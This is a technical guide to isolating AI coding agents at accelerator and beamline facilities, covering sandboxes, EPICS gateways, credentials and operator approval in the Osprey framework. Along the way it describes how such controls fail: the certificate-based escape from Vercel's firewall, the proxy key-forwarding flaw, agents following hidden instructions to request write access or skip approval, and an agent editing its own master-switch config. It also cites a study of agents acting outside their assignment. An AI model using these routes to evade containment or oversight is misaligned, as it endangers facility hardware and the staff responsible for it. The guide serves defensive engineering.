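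The agent needs to reach a model, but the code it generates doesn't have to share that connection. Du and colleagues recommend running the agent on a computer that can reach the instrument controls, usually on an isolated private network, and choosing an inference service that is accessible from there. At Argonne, this can be Argo, the laboratory's own service, or a model that staff host locally. If the agent runs on one machine and sends its scripts to a sandbox on another, only the agent needs access to the model. If a coding agent runs inside the same sandbox as its scripts, the scripts can reach the inference service too.

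The sandbox often doesn't need to connect to data services either. A fixed tool can fetch the archived values and save them as a file, which the sandbox mounts read-only. Code that reads live values from the control system needs its own container, separate from anything that can write to the machine. Some heavy computation needs no generated code. Argonne runs image segmentation and some reconstructions on its Polaris supercomputer as external services, so an agent can call a reviewed program instead of writing a new one.

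Every address on the allowlist extends what the code can reach. A permitted server has its own software flaws, accounts and connections, and code that takes it over, or merely gets it to fetch something, can use those connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) makes this point about a package server, which was the way out in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Staff reviewing an allowlist usually check what data could leave through each entry. They also need to check what each server can contact and whose access rights it uses.

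### How an outbound filter can fail

In Vercel's sandbox, each customer's code runs in a container inside its own Firecracker virtual machine, and the firewall runs on the host, outside both, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. Even code with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine therefore can't switch the firewall off. This is much stronger protection than a proxy address in the program's settings, which the program can ignore.

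*A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how Vercel's firewall checks network traffic. When the code opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the hostname from the unencrypted start of the exchange and compares it with the permitted names. It also checks the IP address against the permitted ranges and filters DNS queries by the same rules. Ordinary permitted traffic then passes through without decryption.

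Two months later, the security start-up AIR reported a way around this filter. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that the weakness involved digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. While an approved server processed a certificate from the sandbox, it could contact an unapproved server and pass on information. The firewall did not block this because the sandbox never connected directly to the unapproved server.

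When the report appeared in October 2026, Vercel had no patch and, according to AIR's Niv Hoffman, did not yet know how to make one. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. These details come from AIR, which found the flaw and sells security products, and Vercel had not yet commented to Smalley. Regardless of this report, any filter that checks only the first connection has no control over what the approved server does next.

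A facility should restrict the approved servers as well. An inference server on the private network should not be able to open connections to the internet, and a data server should contact only its own storage. An institutional service that forwards prompts to a commercial provider can't meet this condition, so staff should treat whatever they send to it as data that leaves the site. If the sandbox has no permitted addresses, code inside it can't reach an approved server to misuse it.

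### Supply packages offline

Agents often try to install missing Python packages. An open connection to a public package index would let the code upload data as well as download packages. An internal package server reduces this risk, but it needs its own internet connection to fetch new packages, so adding it to an allowlist is risky.

An offline package set removes the service. Staff build an image that contains the packages a beamline uses, fix the exact version of each and check the downloaded files against known checksums. The sandbox mounts the image read-only. Installing a package can run code from it, so staff should build the image on a machine that holds no experimental data. Du and colleagues warn that packages for different instruments can conflict, and that some need old Python versions or legacy libraries. One image for each analysis technique is therefore easier to maintain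 than one for the whole facility.

An agent that needs a package missing from the image has to work without it or ask staff to add it, and a visitor working at 3 a.m. may not want to wait. Vercel offers a compromise in which the sandbox starts with internet access, installs its packages, and loses the connection before untrusted code runs. A facility should mount the data only after the connection is cut, because a malicious package could otherwise read the raw images during installation. A request queue that scans each new package is slower, but it also gives the next group a tested image.

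### Keep credentials in the service that uses them

Credentials are easiest to protect when the analysis code doesn't need them. A script that reads mounted files and has no network access doesn't need a password or an access key, so staff should check that none enters the sandbox through environment variables, configuration files or the user's home directory.

Some jobs must call a protected service. As Tuttle describes, Vercel's firewall can add the service's key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, so code inside can use the service but can't copy the key. The firewall can also restrict the key to one kind of request, such as submitting results. The code can still make any request the key permits, so a key with broad permissions remains dangerous even if it can't be stolen.

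Such a proxy must also tie each key to the right destination. Docker Sandboxes kept keys on the host in this way, but versions before 0.55.0 did not properly restrict keys to the destinations a developer had approved. A changed third-party add-on could make the proxy send a key elsewhere without a new approval, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*. The flaw affected 13 service integrations, although the virtual machine around the agent worked correctly. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026.

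### Example: a 200 GB tomography dataset

This example is illustrative. Its sizes come from arithmetic and its speeds are assumptions, so a facility would replace both with its own measurements.

In tomography, a detector records X-ray images of a sample from many angles, and software reconstructs a three-dimensional volume from them. Suppose a group has 12 scans of 1,500 images each. The detector has 2,560 by 2,160 pixels and stores 2 bytes per pixel, so one image takes about 11 MB, one scan 16.6 GB and the whole set 199 GB. The group asks an agent to correct the images, reconstruct all 12 volumes and measure the pores in each.

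The agent runs on its own host and sends its script to a small job service that staff wrote. The service checks that the user belongs to the experiment, saves the script and submits it to Slurm. The mounts and limits are fixed in the service, and the agent can choose only the script and the scans. The job needs a GPU and the centre's shared disks, so it runs in a rootless Apptainer container.

| Inside the sandbox | Access | Reason |
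|---|---|---|
| Software image | Read-only | Contains Python and the reconstruction packages; a script cannot alter them for the next run |
| `/job` | Read-only | Contains the saved script, so the record matches the code that ran |
| `/data/raw` | Read-only | Contains this experiment's 12 scans and no other group's files |
| `/data/calibration` | Read-only | Contains detector corrections that beamline staff have checked |
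| `/scratch` | Read and write | Holds temporary files, also serves as `/tmp`, and disappears after the job |
| `/output` | Read and write | Receives volumes, measurements, figures and the log |
| GPU device files and driver libraries | One GPU; libraries read-only | The reconstruction needs them, and the libraries must match the host's driver |

The container also has its own process list and a minimal set of standard devices, such as `/dev/null`. It has no home directory, no Slurm commands and no sockets from the host.

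The volumes determine most of the limits. One reconstruction has 2,560 × 2,560 × 2,160 points and takes 57 GB in memory at 4 bytes per point. The corrected images for the same scan take another 33 GB, for a total of 90 GB. The script saves the finished volumes at 2 bytes per point, or 28 GB each, so the output is larger than the raw data.

| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | One scan needs 90 GB; the rest covers libraries and temporary copies |
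| Processor cores | 16 | Enough to prepare images for one GPU, by assumption |
| Processes and threads | 512 | 16 workers with 16 threads each make 256, and the limit allows double |
| GPU | One, not shared | Another job's data should not be in the same GPU's memory |
| Scratch space | 150 GB | The script can move one scan's 90 GB to disk, with room to spare |
| Output space | 400 GB | 12 volumes take 340 GB; the rest is for figures, tables and logs |
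| Output files | 50,000 | Saving every slice as a separate image makes about 26,000 files |
| Running time | 3 hours | The expected time is about 80 minutes |

The time estimate assumes storage that moves 1 GB per second and a reconstruction that takes 6 minutes per scan. Reading and writing then take about 9 minutes, and the 12 reconstructions take 72 minutes. The job service first runs the script on a single scan with a 20-minute limit. If the script has a bug, the group loses 20 minutes instead of 3 hours.

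The job cannot connect to any address outside the container. It keeps only the loopback interface, which lets processes inside the container communicate with one another, because some Python packages use it to coordinate their workers. The host mounts the shared disks before the container starts, so the script can read them without a network connection.

The firewall on the agent's host allows traffic to two addresses on port 443, 192.0.2.10 for the laboratory's inference service and 192.0.2.20 for the job service. (Both addresses come from a range reserved for documentation.) It blocks everything else, including DNS, which the host doesn't need because the addresses are fixed and a local file can hold the two hostnames. The job service keeps the Slurm credential. A small proxy on the agent's host, running under a separate account, holds the inference key and sends it only to 192.0.2.10.

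The agent never receives the dataset. After each run, the job service returns at most 1 MB of log text and 20 preview images of up to 1 MB each. Each run can therefore expose at most 21 MB, about a ten-thousandth of the raw data, even if the inference service forwards prompts to an outside provider. Those previews may be the most valuable part of an unpublished experiment, so the group should agree to the provider before the session starts.

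The main remaining risk is a flaw in the host's kernel or GPU driver. Staff can reduce it by reserving the node for this job, mounting only this experiment's part of the shared file system, and keeping the node off the control network. Reserving a node with four GPUs leaves three of them idle. gVisor would protect more of the kernel, if it supports the centre's GPU and driver. If reading took 40% longer, as in the worst case from *Caging the Agents*, reading the 200 GB would add 80 seconds to an 80-minute job.

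## Separate read access from write access

The tomography job needs no connection to the control system, because its data are already on disk. Other analyses need live values, such as the present beam current, so their sandbox needs a network route to the control system. EPICS reads and writes use the same protocol, so a firewall that lets a script read a PV will normally let it send a write request too. Something along the route therefore has to identify write requests and refuse them.

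### Five places for the boundary

A write request starts as a line in a script. When the script runs, the line calls a function in a Python library, which produces a network message. The message leaves the Jupyter kernel or container that runs the script, passes through a gateway if there is one, and reaches an input/output controller (IOC), the computer that hosts the PV. A facility can stop the request at any of these five points.

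| Boundary | How it works | Who or what can lift it | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the code | A checker looks for write commands before the script runs | Code in a form the checker does not recognise; anyone who can change the mode or the checker | Write commands inside imported packages |
| Library the code calls | A modified write function checks or refuses each call | The generated code, which runs in the same process | Other libraries and separate programs |
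| Separate Jupyter kernels or containers | Analysis and machine control run in environments with different files and network routes | Staff who configure the containers; a fallback that runs code outside them | Anything the read container can still reach |
| Gateway | A separate server passes on reads and refuses writes | Staff who run the gateway; a missing or faulty rules file | Routes around the gateway; devices outside EPICS |
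| Control system's own rules | Each IOC checks the user, the host and the PV | Staff who edit the rules; a client that gives a false name | Changes that one PV causes in another inside the IOC |

Checks on the text and in the library are part of the agent's own software. They catch many mistakes and can return a clear error message before anything reaches the network. However, a script can get past them by accident. For example, a script that calls a beamline package's `align_sample()` function may contain no write command itself, even though the function moves several motors. A modified library would catch this if the package used that library, but not if the package started a separate program to move the motors.

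Separate Jupyter kernels provide little isolation by themselves, because two kernels running on one computer under the same account can reach the same files and network addresses. The isolation comes from running each kernel in its own container and limiting which networks that container can reach.

### Osprey's read and write containers

Osprey, the framework behind the ALS assistant, combines several of these boundaries. Osprey's *Python Execution Service* describes an `execute` tool that the agent uses to submit Python code, a description of the code and an execution mode. In the default `readonly` mode, Osprey rejects any script in which it detects a write command. The `readwrite` mode allows write commands. Staff can configure a separate container for each mode, as the example configuration does. Osprey sends the script to a Jupyter kernel in the corresponding container and returns the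 results.

The agent chooses the mode, so the default only protects against scripts that write by mistake. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction could request `readwrite`. Osprey therefore adds an operator's approval and a master switch, `writes_enabled`. When staff set the switch to false, it blocks writes from both scripts and the separate tool for setting a single PV, according to Osprey's *Architecture Overview*.

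An earlier version of the software chose the environment automatically. In *Source code for framework.services.python_executor.execution_control*, a script gets write access only if a check finds a write command in it and the facility has enabled writes. Every other script gets the read-only environment. If the software can't load its configuration, it treats writes as disabled.

This rule works well even when detection fails. If the checker misses a write command, the script goes to the read-only environment, where the command should fail. Because the checker has already let the script through, this protection depends on the environment having no way to write. The current version rejects a script as soon as it detects a write in read-only mode, which also keeps the script from doing half its work before its first write fails.

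What a script can do depends on where its container can connect. The port numbers are only the addresses where Osprey delivers code, so they don't make one container safer than the other. The read container should be able to connect only to a read-only gateway. It should not be able to connect to port 8089, because the write container executes the code it receives there.

In the ALS preset in Osprey's *Part 3*, the read and write gateways share a hostname but use different ports, 5064 for reading and 5084 for writing. A firewall rule that permits the whole host would let the read container reach both gateways, so the rule has to specify port 5064.

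Staff should also check which gateway the software actually uses. The documentation describes separate entries for reading and writing, but the published source code of Osprey's EPICS connector uses the read entry for both. If that gateway is strictly read-only, approved writes through this connector would fail. Someone might then try to fix the problem by putting the write gateway's address in the read entry, which would give every analysis script a route for writing. The connector stores the address in environment variables, which other code in the same process can change, so only the network can enforce the choice of gateway.

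### When the containers are unavailable

Osprey can also run scripts without containers. Staff can choose this in the configuration, and the service falls back to it when containers are unavailable. The script then runs as a subprocess, an ordinary process on the same computer as the service. Osprey still ends it after a time limit, 10 minutes by default.

The fallback removes the container's separate file system and network, so the script can use everything its account can reach on the service's host. If that host can reach the write gateway, the script can too. The script also uses the service's Python installation unless staff specify another.

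In local read-only mode, Osprey still checks the script's text and wraps the script in code that replaces functions such as `epics.caput()`, the usual Python call for setting a PV. As documented, the replacement checks each value against a database of limits and allows those within the limits. A write that the text check misses could therefore reach the machine if its value is within the limits.

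The log still describes the mode as read-only, as in this line from a tutorial run: "LOCAL EXECUTION: Running code in read_only mode". An operator who notices only the last part could assume that a container enforces read-only access. Local execution is a reasonable choice for the tutorial because its hardware is simulated.

The subprocess starts in the project folder so that scripts can find their data easily. That folder also holds the configuration file with the master switch, so the account that runs the scripts must not have permission to change this file.

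On a production machine, the service should fail closed. If the read container does not respond, the agent should get an error, and operators can use their normal control-room displays until staff restart the container. A facility that can't accept this interruption can keep a second read container on another host. Local execution is better kept for development computers that have no route to the production machine.

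### Why a gateway is a stronger boundary

Du and colleagues consider a dedicated EPICS gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing. Their proposed gateway gives agents access to a named subset of PVs, read-only by default, and permits writes only to those a particular workflow requires. It sits between the agent's host and the control system, so it applies its rules to every request from that host. These rules stay the same if the coding agent is updated, a script opens its own EPICS connection, or Osprey falls back to local execution. Staff can also log and limit the agent's traffic without affecting other users.

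Facilities have long restricted people in the same way. When Evans wrote his guide, the APS ran about 60 gateways. The main one gave office computers read-only access to between 10,000 and 30,000 PVs on about 300 IOCs. Each experimental team had its own gateway, with read access to the machine's PVs and write access to the team's PVs. Setting up a gateway for an agent is therefore familiar work and requires no new control software. Andrew Johnson pointed out on the EPICS developers' mailing list that separate gateways on other ports could provide read-only access with any EPICS version, and Lange (2024) agreed in *Re: separate ca/pva ports for r/w and r/o access?*.

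A gateway protects the control network only if it is the agent's only route there. A host with a second network card on that network, or a container attached to the network, can contact the IOCs directly. A gateway also protects only PVs, so it can't stop a script from sending commands to a motor controller that accepts them on its own network port. Du and colleagues report no test that compares a gateway with other boundaries. Even so, a script can change a rule in its own process more easily than one on a computer where it has no account.

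Two files define what a gateway permits. One lists the PV names that clients may use, and the other sets the access rules. For a read-only gateway, both can be short. The PV names in this example are invented:

```
# gateway.pvlist
EVALUATION ORDER ALLOW, DENY
SR:.*:CURRENT:RB   ALLOW   AGENT_READ   1
SR:.*:GAP:RB       ALLOW   AGENT_READ   1

# gateway.access
ASG(DEFAULT)    { RULE(1, NONE) }
ASG(AGENT_READ) { RULE(1, READ) }
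```

The name patterns cover only measured magnet currents and insertion-device gaps. The access security group (ASG) `AGENT_READ` has a read rule but no write rule, so the gateway rejects every write to these PVs.

If staff start the gateway without naming a PV list, it allows every PV name. If it can't read the rules when it reloads them, it returns to its default rules instead of keeping the previous ones. Those defaults may allow more than staff intended, so staff need to check what they permit. The gateway also publishes some PVs of its own, and an agent's list should leave these out because writing to them can make the gateway reload its rules or shut down.

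At ISIS, a neutron and muon source in Britain, the gateway software for PV Access, a newer EPICS protocol, could not read the facility's rules file, so staff made the whole gateway read-only. *PVAccess Gateways*, a page in the facility's documentation, notes that this is unlikely to matter in practice, because the protocol's obvious uses, such as transferring detector images, mainly involve reading. Refusing all writes when the detailed rules don't work is a sensible choice for an agent's gateway too.

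### The control system's own access rules

An IOC can apply the same kind of rules to each network request. According to EPICS's *IOC Access Security*, each record, the database entry behind a PV, belongs to an access security group. The group's rules set access to none, read or write. A rule can apply to everyone or only to listed users, host computers, or a combination of the two.

Rules can also depend on the state of the machine. In the documentation's example, engineers can change most settings of a linear accelerator only when it is not in operation. The IBEX control software at ISIS supports a similar rule, under which anyone can read a PV but only listed machines can write to it, and only while another PV is zero. An agent's write access could depend on a PV that only an operator can set, so the access would end as soon as the operator reset that PV.

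In EPICS, adding a rule never takes access away, because a client gets the widest access that any matching rule grants. A new read-only rule for an agent therefore has no effect while an older rule lets everyone write. A misspelled group name can also loosen access, because EPICS puts a record with an unknown group name into the default group, which may have looser rules. The tool that checks a rules file finds syntax errors but not logic errors.

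Access security is optional, and an IOC that starts without a rules file does not restrict access. If the file exists but contains an error at start-up, the IOC denies all access. The rules don't apply inside an IOC, where one record can pass a value to another through an internal link. A permitted write to one PV may therefore change another that the client could not set directly. Before staff let an agent write to a PV, they should check which other PVs the write could change through these links.

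### How far to trust a client's identity

Access rules for users and hosts depend on accurate names. In Channel Access, the older EPICS protocol, the client's library normally supplies the user name and host name, and the IOC does not verify them. A rule based on user names will therefore stop a script that runs under the wrong account, but not code that gives a false name. The EPICS developers write that they made no attempt to protect against a "sophisticated saboteur" and rely on network and physical security instead.

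PV Access uses the client's network address instead of the hostname the client supplies, and staff can configure Channel Access to do the same. An address is harder to fake, but it doesn't identify which program on a computer is connecting. Containers on one host often share its address, so an IOC or gateway may not be able to tell Osprey's read container from its write container. Running the two containers on different hosts avoids this problem. In both protocols, the user's name still comes from the client.

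IOCs receive every request from the gateway itself, so they cannot identify the user behind it. Staff can use this to block writes through the read gateway by leaving its host out of every IOC rule that grants write access. The IOCs will then refuse the gateway's writes even if it later loads the wrong rules. The gateway's identity is fairly trustworthy because staff control its software and no generated code runs on it.

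The layout below combines these restrictions, using the ALS port numbers as an example. It assumes each component has its own host or network address.

| Component | Connections it needs | Connections to block |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Inference service and tool servers | Both gateways and all IOCs |
| Read container | Read gateway on port 5064 | Write gateway, write container, IOCs and internet |
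| Write service | Write gateway on port 5084 | IOCs, raw-data storage and internet |
| Read gateway | IOCs, whose rules give it no write access | Internet |
| Write gateway | IOCs, whose rules let it set only the required PVs | Internet |

### What secure PV Access changes

Secure PV Access lets clients and servers verify each other's identity with digital certificates when they open an encrypted connection, according to the developer documentation in *security AuthN & AuthZ*. Access rules can then depend on whether the client has a certificate, which authority issued it and whether the connection is encrypted. A facility could give its analysis service a certificate that permits only reading and its write service one that permits selected writes.

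Older clients can still connect with an unverified name or no name at all, so rules for write access have to require a certificate, or the old weakness remains. Staff also need to check that their IOCs, gateways and client programs all support the new protocol.

A certificate is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. A facility can issue certificates based on a login through Kerberos or LDAP, two common systems for verifying users. The simplest method accepts whatever name the applicant enters, and an administrator must approve the certificate before it becomes valid. If the administrator approves requests without checking them, an applicant can get a valid certificate under a false name.

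Each client keeps its certificate and private key in a file. Like any other credential, the write service's file should never enter the analysis sandbox or the agent's home directory.

The developers also plan for certificates that last for decades and that administrators can revoke, because replacing a certificate requires a new connection, and even a very short break can trigger a safety mechanism and disrupt an experiment. Staff can choose a much shorter period for an agent's certificate, because an analysis service can usually tolerate a reconnection.

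### Apply the same split to data

A facility can protect data files at similar points. A read-only mount, which Du and colleagues recommend for experiment inputs, works like the read container. A file server that shares raw data with analysis computers as read-only works like a gateway. Even an administrator on one of those computers then can't make the files writable by changing a mount option.

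The detector's acquisition software still has to write the raw data once, so it can have its own account, the only one allowed to create files in the raw-data folder. When a scan is complete, the storage system can make the scan's files immutable, so that nobody can change or delete them before a fixed date. Staff should also record a checksum for each file, a short value calculated from its contents, which will reveal any later damage. If a file header contains the wrong sample name, a separate correction file can record the right one without changing the original.

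Archived PV values need a similar arrangement. Osprey queries the archive through a service with its own address, so a request for last month's magnet currents doesn't have to involve the IOCs. A facility can also give agents a replica of the archive, which receives new values from the original but sends nothing back. A query over two years of data slows only the replica, and a mistake cannot alter the original. The replica needs extra storage. It may also be a little out of date, so scripts that need the machine's current state should use the read gateway.

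The sandbox can write derived results, such as corrected images, fitted values and reconstructed volumes, to its output folder. A separate service can then copy accepted files to the group's results area. This service should create a new folder for every run. Otherwise, an agent that repeats an analysis could overwrite a result that a scientist has already checked.

The service can also save each result with the script, the software image version and the checksums of the raw files. Du and colleagues recommend that analysis tools return plots, parameter tables and fit reports as well as a final answer. An expert can then see, for example, which values the software held fixed during a fit.

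Some derived results later become inputs. If an agent calculates a new detector correction, any mistakes in it will affect every analysis that uses it. The correction file should remain with the agent's other results until beamline staff have checked it and copied it to the read-only calibration folder. The agent doesn't need permission to replace the current correction in order to calculate a new one.

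### When reading does harm

Read-only access prevents a script from changing a setting, but too many reads can still disrupt the machine's computers. Each direct connection uses resources on an IOC that also helps run the accelerator, and a model can easily write a loop that reads thousands of PVs. According to a comment in Osprey's connector code, rapid reads of the same PV can flood an IOC with subscriptions and crash some software-only IOCs. The connector therefore reuses one connection for each PV, but a script that calls the EPICS library directly bypasses this safeguard.

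A gateway reduces the load on input/output controllers (IOCs) by sharing one connection per process variable among clients. It normally returns stored values, which may miss changes too small for the IOC to publish. Stored values are fine for plotting the beam current over a day, but not for studying tiny fluctuations. Staff can configure the gateway to fetch the current value for each request, but this increases traffic to the IOCs.

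Invented PV names also create network traffic. A client looks for a PV by sending search messages to servers, up to 100 times over about 8 minutes, as Evans explains. Every server that receives one has to check whether it has the PV. A script with 500 wrong names could cause up to 50,000 search messages. A gateway can reject names that aren't on its allowlist without searching the IOCs. An agent can avoid most of these searches by looking up each name in a PV database first, as the ALS assistant does.

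At beamlines, a read may also interfere with a running measurement. The APS avoids this with a tool server called BAIT MCP, which sends requests to the software that runs measurement procedures. The server submits reads as background tasks, so an agent can check a motor's position during a scan without disturbing the scan.

Read access alone can expose confidential data. Sample names, X-ray energies and scan ranges can reveal what a company is studying, and an agent may send them to an outside model provider. The simplest example in the EPICS documentation lets anyone read every PV. That may suit a control room, but an agent's gateway should let it read only the PVs its tasks require.

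Osprey limits how much data reaches the model, mainly because long data series would fill its input. In the tutorial, the system retrieves 10,000 archived points but prepares a summary with at most 10 sample points per PV and a few statistics. It also cuts a script's printed output to 500 characters and saves the full text in a file. Shortening the output reduces disclosure only if the agent can't open that file. Even a short summary can be sensitive, because the maximum or average may be the result the group wants to keep private.

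Some data can be collected only by operating a device. To acquire an image, a beamline may have to move motors, open a shutter and expose the sample to X-rays, which can damage it. Du and colleagues recommend combining these steps in a single tool, so an operation with a harmless name such as `acquire_image` can change the state of the instrument. Simple queries can have side effects too. Many laboratory instruments clear their error register when a program reads it, so a script that queries one directly could erase a warning before the control software records it.

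Staff should therefore classify operations by what they do to the instrument. The read-only channel is enough for reading a stored value through the gateway. Acquiring an image needs the write-enabled channel, even if the user only wants to look at the sample. For the 60 Hz search at the APS, a fixed tool could set the trigger through a gateway that permits writes only to those trigger PVs. The tool could then save the waveforms to a file, and the agent's analysis script would need permission only to read that file.

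## Review scripts and approve writes

Firing a trigger or moving an insertion device requires a write-enabled channel, so a facility has to decide which scripts may use one. Software can check a script's text, and an operator can then approve, edit or reject it. Osprey's documentation describes both steps. However, Osprey's approval process changed between December 2025 and June 2026, and more of it may now depend on the language model.

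### From generated code to a decision

This short script, adapted from an example in Osprey's *Python Execution*, sets an alarm when the beam current is low:

```
current = epics.caget("SR:BEAM:CURRENT")
if current < 400:
    epics.caput("SR:ALARM:STATUS", 1)
```

The first line reads a PV and the last line sets another. In the June 2026 version of Osprey, the agent writes the script itself and submits it through the `execute` tool. Osprey first scans the text for risky constructs. It blocks scripts that build and evaluate new code while running, choose their imports at run time or start other programs, because any of these can run commands that a reviewer would not see in the text.

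The alarm script does none of this, so it passes. The same check can block legitimate work, such as a script that starts a separate reconstruction program. Staff can offer that program as a reviewed tool instead.

Osprey then searches the script's text for control-system commands and finds one read and one write. If the agent has left the mode at `readonly`, Osprey rejects the whole script, so the script can't read the beam current either. To set the alarm, the agent must ask the user to confirm and submit the script again in `readwrite` mode. If staff have switched off writes for the whole installation, Osprey blocks this request too. Otherwise, the script can run in the write container.

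### What text patterns can catch

Osprey finds control-system commands with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Staff list the patterns in a configuration file. The December 2025 documentation gives four for EPICS:

| Text the pattern matches | What it is meant to find | Harmless code it also matches |
|---|---|---|
| `epics.caput(` | A command that sets a PV | A comment that warns against using `epics.caput()` |
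| `.put(` | A command that sets a PV through a Python object | `frames.put(image)`, which adds an image to a queue |
| `epics.caget(` | A command that reads a PV | A printed message that mentions `epics.caget()` |
| `.get(` | A command that reads a PV through a Python object | `settings.get("exposure")`, which looks up a value in a dictionary |

Osprey flags a script if a pattern matches anywhere in it. The pattern for `.put(` matches regardless of what kind of object comes before the dot. Analysis programs often share images among several processor cores through queues, which also use `.put(` to add items, so Osprey can flag a script that has no connection to hardware.

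A false match on `.get(` does little harm, because both modes allow reading. But it makes the list of detected reads less useful, since many Python scripts use `.get(` to look up values in dictionaries.

A false match on `.put(` causes more trouble. Under the December design, it could trigger an approval request for a harmless script. Under the June design, it makes read-only mode reject the script. The agent might then request `readwrite` to get the analysis to run, which would move the script into the container that can change the machine. An error message that names the matching text would help the agent correct the script instead. Staff could also narrow the pattern, but it would then miss more real writes.

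Missed writes are the more serious problem, because checking against a list of known write commands misses any command that isn't listed. By May 2026, the detector also detected `write_channel()`, Osprey's own function for setting a PV. Staff can add the write functions from their own beamline packages, much as Osprey's documentation adds patterns for Tango, another control system, but no list will cover every package a script might import.

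A gateway blocks writes more reliably than pattern detection, but pattern detection still helps catch honest mistakes early, choose the right mode and show an operator which lines to read first.

### How approval changed

In the December 2025 design, Osprey's own service managed the whole sequence. It had a language model generate the code, checked the code's text and decided whether the script needed approval. If so, the service paused and used LangGraph, a software library for agent workflows, to save the job's state and resume it after a person responded. Nothing the model wrote could start the script during the pause.

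Staff could choose among three approval modes. Every Python script needed approval in `all_code` mode, and none did in `disabled` mode. In `epics_writes` mode, only scripts with a detected write needed approval. Osprey recommended this mode and later renamed it `control_writes` so that the name would also suit control systems other than EPICS.

`control_writes` pauses for approval only when text patterns detect a write, so a write they miss doesn't trigger the pause. `all_code` pauses for all code, which avoids this problem, but someone then has to approve even scripts that only make plots.

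According to the technical reference for Osprey's *Human Approval*, all code needed approval by default if a setting was missing. A global setting could still switch off approval everywhere. In their 2025 paper on the framework, Hellert and colleagues described typed commands that let operators change the approval settings during a session. A beamline should not let visiting users change these settings, since they could turn off the check on their own requests.

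By June 2026, Osprey no longer had its own code-generation pipeline, and the agent generated the code itself. The documentation now says that the agent asks the user to approve a script before calling `execute` in `readwrite` mode. There is no separate approval interface. The documentation describes no safeguard that would stop the call if the model fails to ask or follows a hidden instruction not to.

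Direct writes, which set a PV without a script, have a stronger safeguard. The agent calls a tool named `channel_write`, and Claude Code runs a series of hooks before the tool can act. Hooks are commands that run automatically at fixed points. Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, recommends them for rules that must apply every time, regardless of the model's output. In Osprey, one hook checks the master switch for writes, another checks the value against the PV's limits, and a third prompts a person for approval.

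Only some of these hooks apply to scripts. The master switch covers both `channel_write` and `execute`, but the limits hook covers only `channel_write`. The approval hook follows a separate policy for each tool: `always`, `skip` or `selective` (which lets Claude decide). Osprey's documentation doesn't state which policy applies to `execute`, and Osprey's *MCP Servers* marks only `channel_write` as requiring human approval.

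Software may therefore require approval for one magnet setting but rely on the model to request approval for a script that makes hundreds of them. In their May 2026 status paper, Hellert and colleagues wrote that no command affecting the machine proceeds without an operator's explicit consent. Before relying on that statement, a facility should check how its own installation handles `execute`.

### Which gates the software enforces

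The table separates the gates that software applies from those that depend on the model's cooperation. `CLAUDE.md` is a file of instructions, including safety rules, that the agent reads when it starts.

| Gate | Applied by | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Block on risky constructs | Software | The construct is visible in the script's text |
| Rejection of writes in `readonly` mode | Software | A pattern matches the write command |
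| Choice of `readonly` or `readwrite` | Model | The model requests only the access it needs |
| Pause before a script that writes (December 2025) | Software | A pattern matches the command, or staff have chosen `all_code` |
| Confirmation before a `readwrite` script (June 2026) | Model, unless staff add a hook | The model asks and waits for an answer |
| Master switch for writes | Software | The agent cannot change the configuration |
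| Approval before a direct write | Software | Staff have set the policy to `always` |
| Safety rules in `CLAUDE.md` | Model | The model follows the instructions |

Two studies in Rashidi's survey suggest how much this difference matters. One, the study of agents acting outside their assignment, covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code's rate of doing so was 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating what it was authorised to do, and 0.0% when they kept it. A safeguard that relies on the model can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the model's instructions.

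The other study tested Open Agent Passport, which applies fixed rules before each tool call. With a strict policy, the attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. Its developers assumed that attackers could not tamper with the software enforcing the rules. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable. Both support putting important checks outside the model.

A facility can do this for scripts with its own hook, which can inspect what the agent has submitted. In Anthropic's example for software releases, a script reads the version and ticket number from the agent's request, then checks whether someone has approved that ticket for that version. A hook for `execute` could let `readonly` requests through and ask an operator about `readwrite` ones. Setting the policy for `execute` to `always` would also interrupt harmless analyses, because both modes use the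 same tool.

Facilities can also offer separate tools for analysis and machine control. Osprey's *Add an MCP Server* explains how staff can list a custom server's tools under `allow` or `ask`. Only the machine-control tool would need to be under `ask`.

Hooks protect the machine only if the agent can't change their settings or the records they read. One of Osprey's standard tools, `setup_patch`, can modify the configuration file that contains the master switch. On a production machine, staff should disable this tool and protect the file itself. Osprey also has tools that execute Python code to draw plots and dashboards. Staff should confirm that this code goes through the same checks and runs in the same containers as code sent to `execute`.

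Software gates can have bugs. Rashidi cites a since-fixed flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 that let code from an untrusted project run before the user had accepted the trust dialog. A read-only gateway would still have refused any writes sent through it.

Osprey's *How-To Guides* describes agent runs that start on a timer or in response to an outside event, possibly with nobody at the screen. If a hook asks for approval in a non-interactive run, Claude Code refuses the tool call. An instruction to ask the user doesn't trigger this refusal on its own. Unattended runs should therefore have read-only access, which is enough for a nightly report on the machine.

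### One approval for an hour of settings

One approval can cover a great deal, as the insertion-device experiment at the ALS shows. The experiment used an earlier version of Osprey, which the ALS had configured to require an operator's approval for all write access.

Of the agent's three scripts, only the second, which ran the scan, needed write access. Because only writes required approval, the operator had to approve just that script, rather than all three as `all_code` would have required.

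The user asked the agent to move each device from its maximum to its minimum gap and back, sampling the range at 30 points. At each point, the script had to wait 5 seconds and then measure the vertical beam size 5 times at 5 Hz, which takes at least 6 seconds in total.

Hellert and colleagues call this a "30-point bidirectional gap sweep", which could mean 30 points in each direction or 30 altogether. The request was for 30 points across the gap range, so 30 per direction is the more natural reading. The table gives the result for both. The times exclude device movement.

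| | 30 points in each direction | 30 points altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Settings per device | 60 | 30 |
| Beam-size readings per device | 300 | 150 |
| Minimum time per device | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Devices that fit into one hour | At most 10 | At most 20 |

Hellert and colleagues don't give the number of devices, but the whole measurement took about an hour. At 6 seconds per setting, that allows at most 600 settings. If the operator approved the scan script once, that approval may have covered several hundred changes to the machine.

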